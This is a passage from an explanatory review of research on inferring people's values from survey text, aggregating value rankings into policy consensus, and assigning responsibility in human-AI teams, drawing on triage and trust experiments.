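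Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025) published a journal version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. AlgoSoc, another research programme, also lists it among its publications, so the centre may share the credit.

### Software that reads values in text

A municipality cannot pay four annotators for every survey, so the method needs software that recognises values in what people write. Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, on the labelled reasons. It reached an F1-score of 0.64, where 1 means it found every label and added no wrong ones. Two English models, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored 0.65 on an English translation of the reasons.

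To make good use of people's time, they also proposed that an agent approach the participants whose choices implied a ranking most unlike the one implied by their reasons. The agent would ask whether it had understood their reasons correctly, and the answers would be used to correct those participants' rankings and train the software. In a simulation that took the answers from the existing labels, this worked no better than picking participants at random. The rule tended to select people who had written very little, because their reasons gave rankings full of ties, which look very different from any ranking based on choices.

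Training the software on one survey may also not prepare it for the next. People use different words to discuss freedom in a debate about face masks than in one about wind turbines. In his dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio (2024) examined this using some 35,000 tweets on several topics, labelled with general moral values such as care and fairness. The classifier, a 2018 language model called BERT, could apply part of what it had learned to a new topic, but further training on that topic could make it worse at the old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A council that retrains one classifier for each new consultation should therefore keep testing it on the earlier ones.

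BERT and RobBERT are small and old by today's standards, and nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2025 come closest. *MoVa* presents a way of prompting a language model to label moral values and tests it on five new sets of texts. Prompting does not change the model, so it avoids the problem of forgetting. However, *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* reports a clear gap between a model's results on its training examples and on new ones. It suggests that the gap arises because very different situations can fall under the same moral value, while language models learn mainly from which words occur together. If this is right, newer models may narrow the gap but not close it.

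### Combining many rankings into one

A council with 876 value rankings still has to adopt one energy policy. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024), Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues at TU Delft and in Barcelona and Valencia look for the consensus closest to everyone's views. They combine people's value rankings. They separately combine people's views on which policies promote which values, because people can share a value but disagree about what it requires. For example, mourners show respect at a funeral by wearing black in some cultures and white in others.

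"Closest" can mean several things, and a number *p* determines which. For rankings, the method minimises

U = (sum over all people *i* and values *j* of wᵢ × |Rᵢ[j] − R[j]|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where Rᵢ[j] is the position that person *i* gives to value *j*, R[j] is its position in the consensus, and wᵢ is the person's weight. With p = 1, the method minimises the total disagreement, which favours the majority. As *p* grows, large disagreements count for more. At p = ∞, only the largest one counts, so the consensus moves towards whoever is furthest from it. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the two extremes utilitarian and egalitarian and, like Ajmeri and colleagues with Elessar, connect the second with Rawls.

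A simpler example with ratings shows how much the consensus depends on *p*. Suppose four residents rate the importance of the landscape at 2 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 10. The consensus is 2 for p = 1, 3.6 for p = 2 and 6 for p = ∞. With p = 1, the consensus matches four residents' ratings exactly but is 8 points from the fifth's, while with p = ∞ it is 4 points from everyone's.

Protecting the worst-off also lets people gain by exaggerating, as it did with Elessar. If the fifth resident's honest rating were 6, giving it would produce a consensus of 4 at p = ∞, while claiming 10 would produce the 6 she wanted. With p = 1, exaggerating would gain her nothing.

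A single consensus may also represent nobody, for instance when a village is split between two camps. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) used the value systems of the same 876 residents to simulate how groups form around several agreements. Each simulated resident accepts an agreement only if it is close enough to their own values. Fewer groups form when residents are willing to concede more. A strict limit on concessions gave 45 groups, looser limits gave eight and three, and the loosest gave one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups, one of which ranks becoming a major energy supplier first among the six policies, while another ranks it last.

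Residents were closer to their group's agreement than to a single consensus, but that is almost bound to happen. If every resident formed a group of one, each would agree perfectly with their group, but the council would still have every separate view to reconcile. The groups are useful for showing where residents disagree, and perhaps for adopting different policies in different parts of the municipality. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also suggest using them to target marketing or election campaigns, which is a very different purpose from the one for which residents filled in the survey.

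Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also work with groups, but they think the three-step scheme is incomplete because an agent must also learn what each value means in practice, that is, which actions serve it. Their method learns this from people's comparisons of courses of action. It assumes that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean, which the funeral example calls into question. They have tested it only in artificial settings.

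### Objections to inferring values

All three steps assume that people already have value preferences which a survey can uncover, but people may form them only while deciding. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and report, citing Liscio's own work, that people struggle to express values outside concrete examples. In the estimation study, Liscio and colleagues refer to a model in which deliberation forms values, yet they also recommend values to policy-makers because values tend to be stable over time.

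The researchers propose involving people throughout. Software agents would ask participants concrete questions about a choice, and participants would discuss their values with others and could revise their choices afterwards. This is sensible, but the method would then measure rankings that people reached with the help of software, whose questions might have influenced them. There is no evidence yet on whether this happens, because the survey ended before the analysis began. Asking the same residents again after six months would be a simple first test of whether their rankings are stable.

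Giving reasons priority over choices can also be challenged, because the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgements come mostly from intuition and that people construct their reasons afterwards. On this view, the resident who wrote about villages deciding for themselves may simply dislike the energy company. Liscio and colleagues reply that they aim to support public participation and give it legitimacy, not to model how individuals make moral decisions, so they treat valuing as a deliberative process.

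This reply is good enough for a council, which has to respond to the arguments people put forward, whatever their origin. It is less convincing for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, which Liscio also has in mind. If the user's stated reasons are rationalisations, such an agent would serve the values she mentions rather than those that motivate her.

Finally, knowing what people value does not settle what is right. McKinlay and colleagues distinguish the technical problem of making a system follow given values from the normative problem of deciding which values it should follow. They found far less research on the normative problem, and most of it was abstract. They warn that treating the two problems separately hides how they affect each other. They also criticise papers that never define value alignment, including a 2022 paper by Siebert and others, apparently the conference version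 of the estimation study.

Liscio and colleagues answer the main point in a footnote. They class estimating preferences as descriptive ethics, which studies the principles people actually hold, and leave it to normative theories to prescribe how people ought to act. The longer version of their study also defines its task narrowly, as finding how a person ranks a given set of values. This defence works for estimation but not for aggregation, where the choice of *p* is an ethical decision, like the choice of k in Elessar. No value of *p* can give weight to people who were never asked, such as residents of the next municipality who will see the same turbines.

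## Who is responsible in a human-AI team: concepts and experiments

Someone has to choose the number *p*, which sets how much weight a minority gets in a consensus. If a council adopts the resulting policy and it goes wrong, the person who chose *p* and the official who relied on it can each blame the other. Hospitals and banks have the same problem when software advises their staff or makes decisions with them.

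### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" can refer to the future or the past. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a picnic for which Alice is responsible for transport and Bob for food. These are tasks for the future, and it only makes sense to give them to people who are able to do them. If the food never arrives, the question becomes who must answer for that, and there are several ways to be responsible for something that has already happened:

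- **Cause:** someone's action brought the outcome about.
- **Blame:** they caused it and knew what they were doing. A child who kills her father while playing with a pistol caused his death, but may not have known what a pistol can do.
- **Accountability:** they had a task and failed to carry it out.
- **Liability:** they broke a norm that carries a sanction, such as a speed limit.

Someone who had no other option may have caused harm without being morally responsible or liable for it.

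The paper is a research agenda. Its authors include Jonker and Mehdi Dastani of Utrecht, but the other five worked at Southampton, and the affiliations do not connect the paper to the centre.

### A patient who dies after bad advice

Suppose a doctor is sorting patients during an epidemic. An AI adviser recommends an ordinary ward for a man of 58. The doctor had leaned towards intensive care, where a bed was free, but she accepts the advice and the patient dies that night. The ambulance crew had recorded a dangerously low oxygen level, but it did not appear on her screen. The adviser's explanation should have mentioned it, but the developers had left oxygen out. The doctor had not opened the explanation anyway, because eleven people were waiting.

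If intensive care would have saved the patient, her decision was a cause of his death. She is also accountable, because sorting patients was her task. Her liability depends on whether a rule required her to read explanations before accepting advice.

Blame is harder to settle because she did not know about the oxygen. Opening the explanation would not have told her, because the developers had left the oxygen out, and including it would not have helped, because she did not open the explanation. So if people are to blame only for failures without which things would have gone better, neither the doctor nor the developers are to blame for her missing the warning.

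Philosophers call it a responsibility void when a group is responsible but each member's share is unclear. Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller in the desert who has two enemies. One poisons his water, the other empties the canteen, and he dies of thirst. He would still have died if only one of them had acted.

They suggest looking for degrees of responsibility instead of a yes-or-no answer. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own conduct made a difference. For the missed warning, k is 1 for both the doctor and the developers, so each has a degree of responsibility of one half.

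*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this kind of test to situations that involve chance. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why chance matters. If the doctor opens one explanation in five, and half of the explanations contain the crucial reading, she sees it 10% of the time. Complete explanations would raise this to 20%, while reading every explanation would instead raise it to 50%. Her habit now seems to matter much more than the developers' omission. But she may skip explanations because the hospital gives her half a minute per patient, so a fair attribution also has to consider what she was able to do, as the paper proposes.

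### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent such voids. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. *Tracking* requires that a system's behaviour varies with people's relevant moral reasons. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands it both technically and morally.

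*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates these conditions into four properties that designers can work on. Jonker and Van den Hoven co-authored the paper, but it comes from AiTech, Delft's own programme on the subject.

| Property | What it would mean in the triage case |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do | The adviser may recommend a ward, but may not choose between two patients for the last intensive care bed |
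| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The doctor knows that explanations leave out oxygen levels |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | She can overrule the advice and has time to examine the patient first |
| The software's actions link to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility | A log shows who left oxygen out, and that person understood what might follow |

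The third property is the most useful here because it requires that nobody's responsibility exceed their authority, and that nobody's authority exceed their ability. The doctor had full authority to overrule the adviser, but with half a minute and a hidden reading, she had little ability to tell when she should. She should therefore bear less of the responsibility, and the managers who set the pace should bear more. If a hospital merely declares that "the doctor always decides", it makes her take the blame for mistakes without giving her the means to avoid them.

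The other properties are harder to achieve. People disagree about what software ought to do, so the boundaries of its moral domain remain unclear, and someone has to judge when to depart from them. Logs are less useful when dozens of people and several programs contributed to a decision.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and the researchers do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. They found the properties by brainstorming across disciplines, so the list is a well-argued but untested proposal. A hospital could have all four and still treat patients unjustly, because meaningful human control does not stop people from deliberately running an unethical system.

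Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah build on this in a 2023 chapter, *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*. They propose decision-support systems that can reflect on themselves and help their users reflect by pointing out possible moral blind spots. The triage adviser might, for example, detect that it has little data on patients like this one, warn that its recommendation is unreliable, and ask the doctor why she leaned towards intensive care. The doctor would need time to answer. The chapter offers a framework and a way to research it, but does not test a system.

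### Health professionals in a simulated epidemic

Seven health professionals in the Netherlands took on a task much like this in November 2020. In van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, they first sorted 16 simulated patients alone. They then sorted new sets of 16 under three arrangements, always in this order:

- **Advice:** the software recommends a level of care and the person decides.
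- **Division:** the software handles routine patients and passes the morally difficult ones to the person, who can change the allocation.
- **Autonomy:** the software decides everything, and the person watches without being able to intervene.

The researchers interviewed participants about each arrangement, starting from short questionnaires. Participants felt most in control with advice. Five ranked it first, although the paper reports elsewhere that all seven preferred it. Agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" averaged 4.58 out of 5 with advice and 4.16 with division. One participant missed division because of a technical fault. Participants felt least responsible with autonomy, although the software followed priorities they had set in a questionnaire.

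Those priorities represented a person's values only crudely. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Each priority then added or subtracted a quarter of a point, and a patient needed 2.5 points for intensive care. If a participant favoured people under 60 and medical workers, a severely ill retired teacher of 70 and a moderately ill nurse of 40 would both score 2.5, and the autonomous software would give the last bed to whoever came first. Few doctors would recognise that as their own moral judgement, so the participants' unease may be partly due to this particular program.

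In the advice arrangement, the problem was instead that many participants changed their minds when the software disagreed with them. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from ten people with no medical expertise. Participants seldom read the explanations that might have made them more careful, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". The doctor in the invented case behaved the same way.

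Participants rated the scenario's realism at 76 out of 100, but no real lives were at stake and no participant had to face a family or a disciplinary board. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which cannot establish who is responsible. This feeling still matters in practice, because someone who doesn't feel responsible has little reason to check what the software is doing.

The researchers came from TNO, TU Delft and Radboud University, and none listed the centre as an affiliation. However, centre members Jonker and Cavalcante Siebert contributed to the groundwork by co-writing the earlier paper on team designs, *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020).

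*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up that TNO ran in February 2021. The 21 participants had no medical background, and this time the three arrangements came in random order. With advice or division, participants had more control than with autonomy, and their teams followed the triage guidelines better. Autonomy reduced participants' "moral load", the effort of weighing moral principles. That may be a relief to a tired doctor, but it is worrying if she is still accountable for the result.

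The study also tried to measure whether decisions matched participants' own values, which is much harder. If a participant prioritised married patients, sending one to intensive care counted as consistent with their values and sending one home as inconsistent, apparently however mild the symptoms. But hardly anyone who favours married patients when beds are scarce would want to hospitalise those with only mild symptoms.

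*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a similar result from a larger experiment on simulated firefighting. Its 72 participants worked with a more and a less autonomous agent. They trusted the less autonomous agent's morality more and had more meaningful human control when working with it.

### Do people trust an agent that shares their values?

The triage participants trusted advice because of where they thought it came from. People may also trust an adviser who seems to care about the same things they do. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tested this in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* with 89 people aged 22 to 32, recruited through university mailing lists.

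Participants first completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten general values. They then imagined rescuing a hostage from a building, with advice from five agents in turn. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added suggestions that expressed particular values. One agent appealed to the participant's two most important values, the next to the third and fourth, and so on. After each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

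The design did not work as planned, because participants found the second agent more similar to themselves than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ignored the intended order and compared ratings of perceived similarity with ratings of trust. The two had a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match, and similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had ranked highest on both.

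Participants gave both ratings straight after reading the same advice, and anyone who found it sensible could have scored it highly on both, so this does not show that shared values cause trust. The failed design may be the more useful finding. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that some participants who generally value self-direction cared more about security when a kidnapper was in the building. If so, the failure supports Liscio's case for context-specific values.

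The study encourages designers to build agents that express human values, partly because people will trust such agents more. That extra trust would be a drawback in the triage case, where doctors would find it even easier to follow advice without checking it if the adviser sounded like them. The study held the agents' competence constant, so it cannot show whether people would still notice a like-minded agent's mistakes. Its acknowledgements do not name the centre or any other funder.

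### Justifying decisions by a team's norms

The centre does fund a related project, a four-year doctoral position on justifications that Utrecht University advertised in 2025. Myrthe Tielman supervises it with Davide Dell'Anna. An explanation describes what led to a recommendation, whereas a justification shows that the recommendation fits the ethics and norms the doctor's team shares. The triage software might justify passing her a patient by citing the team's rule that only people assign the last bed.

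The project studies how an agent can learn such norms, when the agent should request a justification from a human colleague, and whether justifications improve trust and effectiveness. Its main results are unlikely before about 2029.

In the triage experiment, the software offered explanations when participants were about to go against its advice or its allocation of patients. This suggests a risk in having an agent ask for reasons only when a doctor disagrees, because agreeing then becomes the easy option, and agreeing was the mistake in the invented case. The agent could also ask after some agreements, but this would take more of the doctor's time.

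### Who gets the blame, and who does the checking

Other people may judge the doctor more harshly than she judges herself. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person.

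Autonomy was the best-fitting explanation. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide, so they assigned more responsibility to the human. This is compatible with the triage results, where people felt less responsible as the software became more autonomous. The effect held even when participants imagined themselves as the human in the team, but they assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned others. In the last study, they gave themselves 55.6 points alongside an AI and gave someone else in the same position 64.1. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the participants only imagined the loans. If the pattern holds in hospitals, though, the public may hold a doctor more responsible than her control over the software justifies.

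In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, doubt that assigning shares of responsibility makes sense in large hybrid systems. They point out that individual responsibility usually requires a person to have caused an outcome, known what it would involve and been able to act otherwise. Collective responsibility usually requires members who see themselves as a group and intend the outcome together. Harm that emerges from interactions among many people and programs may meet neither set of conditions. They propose focusing on what the participants owe one another from now on and on improving the system.

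That is good advice for a hospital reviewing its software, but the dead man's family will also want to know who failed him. As the case above shows, when only one doctor, one adviser and one development team are involved, the ordinary questions can settle much of who is responsible. The Oxford argument is stronger for systems in which hundreds of agents act on one another's output.

When many agents share a task, each might leave it to the others to check for failures. Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommend such sharing so that the system survives if one agent fails, but a backup is only useful if somebody notices the failure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly warn that when many people use the same AI system, responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody feels morally engaged. A team could have several agents able to do a job and still name one of them, or preferably a person,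 to check that it gets done.
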